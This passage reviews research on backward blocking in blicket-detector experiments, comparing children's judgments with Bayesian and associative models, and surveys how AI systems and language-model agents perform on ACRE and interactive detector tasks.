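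The comparison is also weak because children could judge B differently in the two conditions without lowering their belief in it. When A fails, B must be a blicket, so belief in B should rise to certainty. A child who learned from A's failure but ignored A's success would still produce a difference. To show backward blocking, an experimenter has to compare B with a block from a pair the child learned nothing more about.

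### When blickets are rare or common

Another experiment in the 2004 study made this comparison and also varied how common blickets were. As McClelland and Thompson describe it, the experiment began with 12 identical-looking blocks, of which 2 were blickets for one group of children and 10 for the other. The children sorted most of the blocks into boxes labelled "blickets" and "not blickets" after seeing each on the machine, and the boxes stayed in view as a reminder. Each child then had a backward-blocking trial with two new blocks, followed by a baseline trial in which another new pair lit the machine together and nothing else happened.

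After the baseline trial, four-year-olds called B a blicket 78% of the time when blickets were rare and 97% when they were common. After backward blocking, the figures were 25% and 81%, falls of 53 and 16 percentage points. The calculation above predicts falls of 38 and 2 points. The children's judgments therefore fell further than predicted in both groups, but they fell more when blickets were rare, as predicted, and the difference between the groups (37 points) was close to the predicted 36.

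The children's answers differed from the calculation mainly in the baseline trial with rare blickets, where they said "blicket" 78% of the time although the probability was only 0.55. This need not be a mistake in reasoning. At that probability, a child who always gives the likelier answer would say "blicket" 100% of the time, while one who matches answers to the probability would say it 55% of the time. The observed figure lies between the two, and yes-or-no answers from a group are not enough to tell which habit the children had.

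Among three-year-olds, the figures after backward blocking were 81% with rare blickets and 88% with common ones. Either the children hardly used the base rate or they could not overcome a preference for saying yes. This may be because they did not yet assume that blickets always work the machine. Griffiths and colleagues cite later work by Sobel and Munro in which children used base rates only if they understood this.

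Sobel (2011) argues that association alone gives no reason for the two groups of four-year-olds to differ, because both saw the same events involving A and B. This is true if every new block starts with a strength of zero. But the blocks looked identical, so an associative learner might well carry over what it had learned about earlier blocks. Suppose the strengths start at 1/6 in the group where blickets are rare and 5/6 in the group where they are common. With the learning rates used above, the amended rule leaves B at 0.34 in the first group and 0.53 in the second. This version of the rule therefore predicts an effect of base rates, though a weaker one than the children showed.

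However, this version has a problem when blickets are common. Two blocks at 5/6 together predict 1.67 of a light, which is more than the machine can produce, so seeing them light it twice lowers each from 0.83 to 0.58. The correct calculation raises them slightly, to 0.86, and the children, at 97%, showed no sign of a fall. Slower learning would reduce the fall, but with learning rates of 0.1 and −0.05, A ends at 0.36 when blickets are rare, well below the 0.70 that B reaches when they are common. Yet nearly every child in both groups called A a blicket, which was not true of B.

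Griffiths and colleagues make a more general objection to starting strengths. A single number cannot represent the difference between every block working 10% of the time and 10% of blocks working every time. A learner needs this distinction to know how much to conclude from a single success. In further experiments, the researchers varied whether the machine was reliable, and both adults and four-year-olds adjusted their conclusions.

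They also tested the arithmetic more precisely with 60 college students. The detector, a disguised coffee maker connected to a computer, supposedly found "super lead" in pencils. Five groups saw different shares of super pencils, from one in six to five in six. The students rated two new pencils from 1 to 7 before seeing them tested, after the pair set off the detector, and again after one did so alone. The 30 average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of the Bayesian model, which had no adjustable parameters, and 0.325 with a standard measure of causal strength that ignores base rates. This supports the Bayesian calculation much more strongly than the children's yes-or-no answers do, but it comes from adults, who can work through such a puzzle deliberately.

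### A network that goes back over the trials

McClelland and Thompson set out to show that a general-purpose neural network could give the children's answers without any mechanism specialised for causal reasoning. Their model has two learning systems. The slow one, which stands for a child's earlier experience, learns from many examples that some kinds of object produce an effect and others don't. Its connections are then frozen. The fast one learns to represent each new block as a pattern of activity, which determines whether the network expects the block to light the machine.

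The network adjusts the descriptions of A and B to fit all the trials as well as possible. It goes through the trials repeatedly, making a small correction each time, until the descriptions stop changing. In backward blocking, the trial with A alone pushes A's description towards that of an effective object. A then accounts for the result of the trial with both blocks, so that trial no longer pushes B's description towards that of an effective object. B's description ends up close to that of a typical block, which the network has learned from the blocks in the two boxes.

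| | Four-year-olds | Bayesian estimate | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare blickets, A and B together only | 78% | 55% | 67% |
| Rare blickets, then A alone | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Common blickets, A and B together only | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| Common blickets, then A alone | 81% | 85% | 84% |

The Bayesian estimates after backward blocking differ slightly from those given earlier because McClelland and Thompson count A as one more blicket. This changes 2 blickets out of 12 to 3 out of 13 (23%), and 10 out of 12 to 11 out of 13 (85%).

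On these data the network does about as well as the Bayesian calculation, and it comes closer to the children's responses in the baseline trials. But it succeeds only because it replays earlier trials. When it learns from each trial once, in the order the children saw them, it fails for the same reason as the Rescorla-Wagner rule. McClelland and Thompson acknowledge this and worry that so much rapid mental replay may be unrealistic.

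The replay also makes the network harder to distinguish from the Bayesian account. With replay, the network searches for strengths for A and B that together explain all the evidence, which is much of what the Bayesian calculation does. The two accounts differ on whether the mind has a mechanism specifically for causal reasoning, and the children's answers on these trials are not enough to settle that. The answers do count against any account in which a child updates one strength per trial and never reconsiders earlier evidence.

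### More blocks and older children

Later experiments with a better control found a less robust effect. McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues compared children's judgements of B after the usual sequence with their judgements after a sequence in which an unrelated block, C, lit the machine alone. In both cases the children learned that another block worked, but only A's success had any bearing on B. Five- and six-year-olds showed backward blocking, but four-year-olds did not. This casts doubt on the 2004 result for four-year-olds, although that study's baseline comparison did show a large fall when blickets were rare. If blickets seemed common to the children in the later experiment, even a careful reasoner would have shown almost no effect.

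Benton, Kamper and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater*, used the same kind of control with three objects. They showed 63 five- and six-year-olds coloured circles that dropped onto a machine on a computer screen. After A, B and C had lit the machine together, either A or an unrelated circle, D, lit it alone. Children showed backward blocking: they were less likely to call B and C blickets after A had lit the machine alone than they were to call the circles in the control condition blickets. When A failed to light the machine, the researchers found no reliable rise in children's belief that B and C were blickets.

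In a second experiment, with 64 children, two of the three circles went back on the machine together. This time the children showed no sign of revising their judgments. Benton and colleagues suggest that extra blocks overload children, who then fall back on simple association. Each added block doubles the number of possible combinations of blickets, from 4 with two blocks to 16 with four. An associative learner only has to track one more associative strength for each added block.

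They also compared a Bayesian model with a simple network whose learning rule is equivalent to Rescorla and Wagner's. The network fitted the data better in 7 of 10 comparisons and the Bayesian model in 2, with one tie. The margins were small. Over all the data, the network's typical error was 0.15 against the Bayesian model's 0.17 in the first experiment, and 0.13 against 0.16 in the second. The network's better average fit also means little because it cannot produce, within a single sequence, the backward blocking that the first experiment found. Its rule leaves B and C unchanged after a trial with A alone.

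The second experiment doesn't clearly support association either. In one condition, all three circles lit the machine, and then A and B together failed to light it. A careful reasoner would conclude that C was the blicket. An associative learner would at least link A and B less strongly to the machine lighting. The children's answers didn't differ reliably between the circles, so they fit neither account. The children may have lost track of the circles or not paid attention to the last event.

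*Encouraging Bayesian inference in a task that assesses 5- and 6-year-olds' Backwards Blocking* describes a follow-up in which children first learned how common blickets were. This information affected their judgments, but an associative model still best fitted their revisions in the complicated trials. Benton and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Benton and Rakison, which used three and four objects and found that adults' backward blocking, unlike the children's, was closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the associative ones.

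People can probably do something close to the Bayesian calculation when they can keep all the evidence in mind. Some four-year-olds manage this with two blocks and a clear base rate. Even six-year-olds often fail with three blocks on a screen, and their errors are too irregular to identify what they do instead.

### Why this is not yet a test of seeing and doing

Backward blocking shows that a learner can use later evidence to revise its beliefs about rival causes. But the same arithmetic applies when no causal relationship is involved. Suppose two sealed envelopes come from a pile in which one in six contains a banknote, and somebody truthfully says that at least one of the two contains a note. The probability that the second envelope contains a note rises from 0.17 to 0.55. If we then open the first envelope, as decided in advance, and find a note, the probability for the second returns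 to 0.17.

The detector also has no confounder, because the experimenter chooses which blocks to put on it and nothing affects both that choice and the light. The machine is therefore as likely to light when the child sees A on it as when the child puts A there, that is, P(light | A) = P(light | do(A)). A learner that ignored the difference between observing and intervening would predict the light just as well. Asking the child to make the machine go doesn't change this, because a child who picks the block most strongly associated with the light will usually succeed.

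Gopnik and colleagues also describe a different apparatus, by Schulz and Gopnik, that does depend on that difference. Two puppets, X and Y, moved up and down together, driven by a mechanism the children could not see. The experimenter told the children that one special puppet always made the other move. She then visibly pulled Y by its stick, and X stayed still. The puppets had always moved together before, but X did not move when the experimenter moved Y, so X must have been moving Y.

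Sixteen four-year-olds chose X as the special puppet 78% of the time. In a control condition, the experimenter placed a rock in front of Y instead of pulling Y, and children chose X 31% of the time. A child could have answered by elimination, since Y had moved once without X and so did not "always" make X move. In a second version, the experimenter said that special puppets "almost always" make others move, so one failure no longer ruled Y out. The experimenter also asked about each puppet separately, so children did not have to choose between them. Gopnik and colleagues report that the results of this version also contradicted the Rescorla-Wagner account, which predicts a yes to both questions if the puppets have moved together often enough.

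## Backward blocking adapted for machine learning systems

*ACRE* (Abstract Causal Reasoning; Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) turns the blicket detector into 30,000 picture puzzles. It tests whether systems that answer questions about images can work out causes, or only count how often each object is present when the machine lights up.

### How an ACRE problem works

Each problem has ten panels. Six context panels show objects on the machine and whether it is lit. Four query panels show only objects, and the system must predict what they would do to the machine by answering "activated", "inactivated" or "undetermined".

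The first three context panels introduce the detector by showing a blicket alone, an ordinary object alone, and then both together. The other three show combinations of new objects, and the detector lights up in one or two of them. Two of the queries are each about a single object. The other two add objects to a context panel in which the detector stayed dark. Zhang and colleagues call these last two queries interventional, but as with the children's detector, there is no confounder that would make intervening give a different result from observing.

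Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, present a library of automatically generated puzzles for language models, including a text version of ACRE. One of its examples has these context panels, with letters here in place of descriptions such as "yellow rubber cylinder":

| Panel | Objects on the machine | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | On |
| 2 | L | Off |
| 3 | K, L | On |
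| 4 | R, S, T, U, V | On |
| 5 | T, U, V | Off |
| 6 | R, S | On |

ACRE has four types of query:

- **Direct** (39% of queries): K lights the machine alone, so the answer for K is "activated".
- **Screening-off** (22%): L was present when the machine lit up in panel 3, but L fails alone, so the answer is "inactivated".
- **Backward-blocking** (27%): R has lit the machine only together with S, and either could be responsible, so the answer is "undetermined".
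- **Indirect** (12%): if panel 6 had shown R and T instead, R would have to be a blicket, because T fails in panel 5.

Zhang and colleagues divided the problems equally into three sets, each with its own training and test problems. In one set, the training and test problems are alike. In the compositional set, the test objects have combinations of shape, material and colour that never appear in training. In the systematic set, the machine lights up in three context panels during training and in four during testing.

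### Where counting fails

These are the percentages of correct answers on the compositional set for some of the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2021:

| System | Direct | Indirect | Screening-off | Backward-blocking | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXGNet (neural network) | 37 | 56 | 0 | 52 | 36 |
| ResNet-MLP (neural network) | 63 | 70 | 31 | 9 | 43 |
| CNN-BERT (neural network) | 54 | 47 | 41 | 29 | 44 |
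| NS-RW (counts co-occurrences) | 92 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 51 |
| NS-PC (tests for independence) | 90 | 29 | 85 | 15 | 62 |
| NS-Opt (fits causal equations) | 93 | 76 | 88 | 13 | 69 |

The last three systems use a neural network to identify the objects and a separate program to infer what they do. NS-RW's program scores each object by how often it appears with a lit machine. This method correctly answers nearly all the direct and indirect queries but almost none of the others, where an object that often appears with a lit machine is not, or may not be, a blicket.

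NS-RW is named after Rescorla and Wagner but omits the main feature of their rule, that objects placed on the machine together compete for strength. With a learning rate of 0.25, the original rule would give K a strength of 0.44 and L a strength of 0.19 after the three introductory panels, so a threshold of 0.3 would classify both correctly. NS-RW's screening-off score is therefore evidence against simple counting, but not against the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

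The neural networks did little better than a system that always answers "activated", which would score about 37%. The correct answer to a backward-blocking query is always "undetermined", so a system that always gave this answer would score 100% on those queries and 27% overall. MXGNet has the highest backward-blocking score in the table, but it got every screening-off query wrong, so it had probably not learned to reason about rival causes.

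NS-PC and NS-Opt handled screening-off well but rarely identified questions that had no definite answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that six panels are too few for reliable independence tests. NS-Opt searches for one set of equations that reproduces the panels, and finding one does not show whether other sets fit equally well.

Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with the abilities of young children, but they base the comparison on the developmental studies, not on scores from people who took ACRE. Those studies mostly used two blocks, while an ACRE problem has five to eight objects. Even six-year-olds often fail with three objects.

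### How far later systems have closed the gap

The 2021 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) describes Aloe, a network that separates each picture into objects and then compares the objects across all the panels. After training on ACRE, Aloe correctly answered 92% of all the compositional queries and 79% of the backward-blocking ones. On the systematic set, its backward-blocking score rose to 94%, but its indirect score fell from 91% to 71%. Aloe may have been more ready to answer "undetermined" on that set, which could explain part of both changes.

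*What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2025) compares later systems. LRR, which had also learned from videos, scored 98% on the compositional set. Yun and colleagues' own system scored 97.5%. It used LLaMA2-7b, a language model from 2023, which they kept frozen while training a new visual component to feed it pictures of the separate objects.

General-purpose models with no training on ACRE have had more varied results:

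| System | Input | Trained on ACRE | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-Opt | Images | Yes | 69% |
| Aloe | Images | Yes | 92% |
| LLaMA2-7b with new visual component | Images of objects | Yes | 97.5% |
| LRR | Images | Yes | 98% |
| GPT-4 | Text | No | 66% |
| GPT-4o, tested by Yun and colleagues | Images | No | 62% |
| GPT-4o, tested by Wang and colleagues | Images | No | 93% |

The last row comes from *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The two GPT-4o scores are hard to reconcile, though the prompts may account for much of the difference. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one prompt for each task, and the models in the other study wrote out their reasoning. If about 27% of the queries were of the backward-blocking type, as in ACRE as a whole, a model that scored 93% must have got at least 74% of those right, even if all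 its errors were on them. A model that scored 66% could have missed every backward-blocking query.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better still. Stojanovski and colleagues report averages for some newer models, but these cover about a hundred different tasks and so don't show how well the models do on ACRE.

Some of the earlier failures came from misreading the images. Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, scored 22% when given the images, 34.5% when it first described each image in words, and 82.5% when given GPT-4o's descriptions. They also checked 50 problems by hand and attributed 32 of LLaVA-1.5's 38 errors to misreading the picture. They counted only the earliest mistake in each problem, so some of those 32 errors may also have involved a reasoning mistake. With GPT-4o's descriptions, all nine remaining errors were in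 reasoning.

Text versions don't require vision, but the scores still depend on details of the test. Gendron, Bao and colleagues transcribed ACRE into words for *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) and reported a score of 1.4% for a version of LLaMA2-7b. Yun and colleagues repeated the test and got 26.4%. They attribute similar gaps on other tasks to the software that reads the model's answers. Both scores are below the 33% expected from guessing.

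### When the "undetermined" label hides the effect

A system can get every ACRE query right without showing backward blocking in the sense used with children. In the example above, R and S light the machine together. If one object in six is a blicket, an extra panel showing S lighting the machine alone would lower the probability that R is a blicket from 0.55 to 0.17, which is the fall the children's experiments test for. But the correct ACRE answer for R is "undetermined" both before and after the extra panel.

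ACRE uses the name "backward-blocking" for any object whose status cannot be determined from the panels. *Towards A Unified Neural Architecture for Visual Recognition and Reasoning* (2023) describes these queries the same way. Yun and colleagues give an example in which a red sphere and a yellow cube light the machine together and neither appears in any other panel. The answer for the sphere is "undetermined", although nothing in the panels could block it.

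In the systematic set, the training problems cannot contain the children's sequence. The machine always lights up in two introductory panels, so a problem with three lit panels has only one lit panel for the remaining objects. The children's sequence requires two, one with A and B together and one with A alone.

The order of events also matters less in ACRE. Unlike children, a network that receives all six panels at once has no earlier judgment of B to revise.

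### Training on the test format

A child meets the detector for a few minutes and gets no marks for earlier answers. Each ACRE set has 6,000 training problems with four queries each, so a system can learn from 24,000 correct answers before its test. That is enough to learn a procedure like this:

1. Rule out every object that was on the machine while it was dark.
2. If the query contains only ruled-out objects, answer "inactivated".
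3. If the query contains all the objects not ruled out from some lit panel, answer "activated".
4. Otherwise, answer "undetermined".

If the detector never makes mistakes, this procedure answers every query correctly. It needs no concept of cause, and could also find which sealed envelopes contain banknotes. The same procedure works for both the compositional set, which changes what the objects look like, and the systematic set, which changes how often the machine lights up.

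Ding and colleagues argue that Aloe's success refutes the idea that neural networks can only find correlations. Its success does show that a network can learn to do more than count how often an object appears with the light. But Aloe learned from thousands of labelled examples which patterns of panels go with which answers, and this is also a kind of correlation. Aloe's result is evidence about what a network can learn from labels, unlike the children's results, which are evidence about the assumptions that children bring to the machine.

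Yun and colleagues measured how much a system can gain from the format alone, using RAVEN, a set of pattern puzzles similar to those in intelligence tests. They adjusted only the input layer of LLaMA2-7b, which converts words into numbers, first on a simple kind of puzzle and then on harder kinds. After the simple puzzles, 80 examples of a harder kind were about as useful as 8,000 without that preparation. The benefit was nearly as large when they repeated the first stage with the answers shuffled at random, so that the model could learn the vocabulary of the puzzles but not how to solve them.

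The same kind of adjustment raised the model's score on the text version of ACRE from 26.4% to nearly 100%. Yun and colleagues suggest that the frozen part of the model could already do much of the reasoning but needed its input in a suitable form, in which case the score before training underestimated the model's ability. They accept that the adjusted layer may have learned part of the task, in which case the score after training overestimates how well the model would do on an unfamiliar problem.

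Training does not always produce a high score. In *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, Jain and Rappazzo (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on Reasoning Gym's version of ACRE. After up to 1,000 training steps with one problem each, the model's best scores averaged between 38.5% and 42.7%, depending on the method. Always answering "activated" would earn a similar score on the original ACRE.

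Reasoning Gym can generate unlimited new problems, which prevents a model from memorising particular answers but not from learning the procedure for solving them. Its instructions also name blicket experiments and explain that certain objects activate the detector, so a language model may recall text about such experiments from its training data.

### A choice between B and a new object

A test based on choices can detect the fall in B's probability that the "undetermined" label does not show. Children faced a similar choice in the 2004 study, and few used B alone to make the machine go after A had lit it. But a child who has just seen A work has good reason to use A, whatever the child believes about B, so the experimenter should take A away.

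In an illustrative design, the agent has learned from many similar blocks that one in six is a blicket. It also knows that one blicket is enough to light the machine. The agent sees A and B light the machine together twice. In the blocking group, A then lights it alone. In the control group, an unrelated block, D, lights it alone. The experimenter removes these blocks and offers the agent a choice between B and a new block, C. The agent puts one on the machine and earns 1 point if the machine lights up.

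| | Probability that B works | Probability that C works |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking group | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Control group | 6/11 = 0.55 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

In the control group, B is a much better choice than a new block. In the blocking group it is no better, so the preference for B should disappear.

An agent with no preference between B and C might still pick B every time out of habit. To distinguish habit from preference, the experimenter can subtract 0.1 points for choosing B in half the episodes and for choosing C in the other half. In the blocking group, an agent that has revised its belief will choose whichever block has no penalty. In the control group, it will choose B even when B has the penalty, because 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 is still above the 0.17 for C. Any penalty between 0 and 0.38 points gives the same predictions.

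### Simple strategies that could imitate the result

The two charges and the control group rule out several simple strategies:

| Strategy | Blocking, B costs 0.1 | Blocking, C costs 0.1 | Control, B costs 0.1 | Control, C costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise belief in B | C | B | B | B |
| Choose the block seen with the light | B | B | B | B |
| Choose the new block | C | C | C | C |
| Choose the free block | C | B | C | B |
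| Avoid any block seen with a known blicket | C | C | B | B |

The original Rescorla-Wagner rule behaves like the strategy in the second row, because A's success leaves B's strength unchanged.

The amended rule, which also changes the strengths of absent blocks, is harder to exclude. With a starting strength of 1/6 and the same learning rates as before, B's strength ends at 0.34 in the blocking group, 0.18 above C's. In the control group, B ends at 0.31 if the rule lowers the strength of every absent block, but stays at 0.42 if it lowers only those that were previously on the machine with the current block. With a charge of 0.1, agents using either version choose B throughout and fail the test. With a charge of 0.2, agents using the second version would pass. The charge should therefore be small, and A should light the machine by itself only once, because each further success would lower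 B's strength again.

The amended rule could still pass with other learning rates, but making blickets common would help to detect it. If five blocks in six are blickets and C costs 0.1, an agent that calculates correctly will choose B in both groups. The amended rule will choose C, because it wrongly lowers the strength of two such blocks when they light the machine together.

The experimenter also has to toss a coin to decide which block to test alone, and keep only the episodes in which that block works. If the experimenter deliberately picked a blicket each time, B would be a blicket in only one of the 11 possible pairs, a probability of 0.09. An agent that had noticed this habit would then be right to prefer C.

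Rewarding the agent on thousands of these choices would teach it the format, as with ACRE. Its training should include single blocks, pairs and other combinations, but not the blocking sequence or the control sequence. The experimenter should then freeze the weights and count only the first choice in each episode, as in the common-cause test. For a language model agent, the test should use an invented machine and not mention blickets.

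## Agents that run their own experiments on a detector

In the tests with children and in ACRE, somebody else decides which objects go on the detector. When the agent decides, its choice of trials shows which possibilities it is trying to tell apart.

Suppose a machine comes with three blocks, A, B and C. Exactly two are blickets, and the rule may be disjunctive or conjunctive. Three possible pairs and two possible rules make six hypotheses. If the agent tests A alone, the machine lights up under only two of the six. If the agent puts all three blocks on, the machine lights up under every hypothesis, so the agent learns nothing.

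When the remaining hypotheses are equally likely, the information gained from a trial, in bits, is:

information gained = log₂(hypotheses before the trial / hypotheses after it)

Testing A gains log₂(6/2) = 1.58 bits if the machine lights up and log₂(6/4) = 0.58 bits if it does not. The expected gain is therefore 1/3 × 1.58 + 2/3 × 0.58 = 0.92 bits. The expected gain from putting all three blocks on is zero.

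An agent's trials can also reveal its overhypothesis, a belief about what kind of rule applies. For example, an agent that expects a disjunctive rule has good reason to test blocks one at a time, while one that expects a conjunctive rule should soon try pairs. But the detector still has no confounder, so free exploration tests how well an agent plans and interprets experiments, not whether it distinguishes seeing from doing.

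### Children exploring freely

Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, gave 85 children aged four and five a detector on a screen. The children first watched a video of two other machines. About half saw that one machine was disjunctive and the other conjunctive, while the rest saw demonstrations that left the rules unclear. Each child then explored a third machine for as long as they liked, using three new blocks, two of which were blickets.

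On average, the children lit the machine in less than 25 seconds but went on exploring for about three minutes. They ran about 12 tests under either rule, disjunctive or conjunctive. Of those who had seen both kinds of rule, 71% collected enough evidence to work out which blocks were blickets, compared with 32% of the others. Knowing which rules were possible seems to have helped them choose useful tests.

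An ideal learner would have needed about 3.5 tests on average. The children ran far more and often still lacked the evidence they needed, partly because about two thirds of them tried the same blocks in different orders. Some also repeated tests, apparently to see whether the machine was reliable. Reordering blocks is sensible if the order might matter, and repeating tests is sensible if the machine might be faulty, but neither helps if the only open questions are which blocks are blickets and whether the rule is disjunctive or conjunctive. A low information score can therefore mean that the agent is considering possibilities the experimenter left out.

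### Learned agents and forced exploration

*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) adapted the task for artificial agents. An agent could test any combination of three objects at each step and move on to a quiz whenever it chose. It then had to classify each object, gaining a point for each correct answer and losing one for each mistake, so the maximum score was 3.

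Agents trained by reinforcement learning could master the rules they met in training, and those with memory learned best. None did well on rules held out of training. The agents could still tell whether an unfamiliar machine was disjunctive or conjunctive, but not which objects were blickets. Kosoy and colleagues acknowledge that there may have been too few hypotheses to learn from. This seems likely, because there were only six in total and Lampinen and colleagues' transformer also needed varied training to cope with a new causal link.

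They also trained a decision transformer, a network that learns from records of another agent's behaviour which actions lead to a given reward. After learning from an agent that acted at random, it earned 0.16 points on average. The random agent had a 50% chance of entering the quiz at each step, so most of its records contained little evidence. When the experimenters forced the random agent to explore for 15 steps before the quiz, a transformer trained on the new records earned 2.37. With five forced steps, the transformer earned 2.06. Transformers trained on records from trained reinforcement learning agents earned at most 0.74.

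This large gain shows that the transformer could identify blickets once its training records contained enough evidence, but not that it could design experiments. Three objects allow only eight combinations, counting the empty machine, so 15 random tests would cover about 87% of them on average. Forced exploration lowered the rewards of the ordinary reinforcement learning agents, so it is not a general remedy.

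The early language models GPT-3 and PaLM received the test results in writing and did not explore. When the prompt demonstrated both rules, they usually recognised which one applied. GPT-3 often named too many blickets, including objects that belonged to other machines.

### Separating experiments from inference

An agent can fail because it ran uninformative trials or because it drew the wrong conclusion from informative ones. *Interactive Visual Reasoning under Uncertainty*, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues, describes IVRE, an interactive detector with pictures that helps to separate these failures. Each problem has nine objects, of which one to four are blickets, and starts with four example panels. The agent then has up to ten trials. At every step it chooses the next trial and reports how likely each object is to be a blicket. Part of the reward depends on how closely this report matches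 what an ideal reasoner would believe given the same evidence. The agent also loses a point at every step where it has not yet classified all nine objects correctly, even if the evidence so far is not enough to do so.

Xu and colleagues tested several hand-written programs alongside learned agents and people:

| Agent | How it chooses trials | How it draws conclusions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
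| Search-Naive | The most uncertain object, alone | Checks every possible set of blickets | 84% |
| Search-Random | A random set of objects | Checks every possible set of blickets | 34% |
| Naive | An untested object, alone | Records the result for that object | 44% |
| Best reinforcement learning agent | Learned | Learned | 46% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Prompted | Prompted | 26% |
| People | Their own choice | Their own judgment | 98% |

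The first two programs use the same inference method, so the 50-point difference between them comes from which trials they run. Naive and Search-Naive both test single objects, and most of the 40-point gap between them comes from inference. The learned agents in the table received a list of the objects instead of pictures. When given pictures, reinforcement learning agents solved fewer than 1% of the problems, which reflects their vision more than their experiments. Every machine in IVRE is disjunctive, so IVRE doesn't test whether an agent would consider another kind of rule.

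### The preference for disjunctive rules

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of which are blickets. At each step, a language model can move one object on or off the machine and check whether the light is on. After up to 32 steps, it has to label each object as a blicket or not.

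The tested models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse when the rule was conjunctive, especially with eight objects. The conjunctive task was not itself harder, since a program that always chose the step with the highest expected information gain solved every problem under both rules in a similar number of steps.

The rules are equally hard because they are mirror images. Under a disjunctive rule, a blicket turns the light on when it is added to an empty machine, and under a conjunctive rule, it turns the light off when it is removed from a full one. In the example with three blocks, the best plan that starts with a single block takes an average of 2.33 tests if the rule is disjunctive and 3 if it is conjunctive. The best plan that starts with a pair takes 3 and 2.33 tests, respectively. An agent that starts with single objects therefore makes conjunctive rules harder for itself.

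To separate the effects of experimentation and inference, GX-Chen and colleagues gave several models the same records of exploration. Every model identified conjunctive blickets more accurately from the ideal program's records than from GPT-4o's, so poor experiments were part of the problem. GPT-4o still did worse on conjunctive rules, although the records left only one possible answer, so its inference was also at fault. DeepSeek-R1 had sometimes explored less efficiently than an agent acting at random, but it was almost perfect with the ideal records, so its main weakness was in running experiments.

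Across models and prompts, accuracy correlated strongly with the information an agent had gained (a rank correlation of 0.76) and more weakly with the number of different combinations it had tried (0.33). Counting new combinations is a common way to measure exploration in reinforcement learning, but an agent can try many combinations that all leave the same hypotheses open.

GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment that psychologists had run on adults and four-year-olds. The learner first saw evidence that a machine was conjunctive, meaning that it needed more than one blicket to light up, and then saw new objects placed on it. One new object did not light the machine alone, but the machine lit up when that object was on it with another, so whether it was a blicket depended on the rule. Four-year-olds tended to call it a blicket, as the earlier evidence suggested, but adults and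 most of the models tended not to. The models may have picked up this preference from text written by adults, but the study did not test this.

In the proposed remedy, the model writes possible rules as short computer programs, and the experimenters discard duplicates so that one favoured kind of rule does not dominate the list. They then ask the model to choose actions that would eliminate as many of the listed rules as possible. After each result, a computer runs the programs and removes those that the result contradicts. With enough distinct hypotheses at the start, the gap between the two rules disappeared. The success is due to both the model and the procedure, because the computer does some of the work.

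### Adults and newer models

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared adults with six language models on a machine with four objects. They called the blickets "nexioms" to make the task less familiar. Success required identifying both the rule and the exact pair of objects:

| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults exploring freely | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
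| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the models lag behind the best human explorers on conjunctive rules, but they define the best explorers as people who made no mistakes, so no model could have been more accurate. GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Its 24 trials with each rule covered only six arrangements of the objects, each repeated four times at a setting that makes a model's answers vary little, so they are weaker evidence than 24 different problems would be.

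Another 102 adults only watched an explorer's tests and results. They had the same evidence, but under the conjunctive rule 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the explorers. The explorers probably did better because they could choose each test to settle a question they already had in mind.

A third group of 102 people proposed tests but received the results of another person's tests. Only 12% of the group identified the right objects under the conjunctive rule. People in this group may have mistaken the results for those of their own tests, which would make the evidence misleading.

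The researchers did not run these two conditions on the models. For a language model, a transcript of its own trials can be identical to a transcript of another copy's trials. The results of watching should then differ from those of exploring only if the transcript leaves out something the explorer had, such as its notes on why it chose each test.

### Tests that could refute the current guess

In a classic experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed too narrow a rule and proposed only triples that fitted it. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers, so every triple they proposed got a yes. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found the same tendency, known as confirmation bias, in eleven language models.

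They divide the number of tests that do not fit the model's current guess by the number that do. A higher ratio suggests less confirmation bias, and models with higher ratios tended to find the hidden rule more often. But Jhaveri and colleagues note that a test that fits the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower.

This problem matters for the detector. Suppose that in the example with three blocks, the agent guesses that A and B are blickets and the rule is disjunctive. All six hypotheses are still open:

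| Blocks tested | Result if the guess is right | Counts as | Hypotheses that would refute the guess | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | Fitting | 4 of 6 | 0.92 bits |
| A and B | On | Fitting | 2 of 6 | 0.92 bits |
| C | Off | Not fitting | 2 of 6 | 0.92 bits |
| A, B and C | On | Fitting | 0 of 6 | 0 bits |

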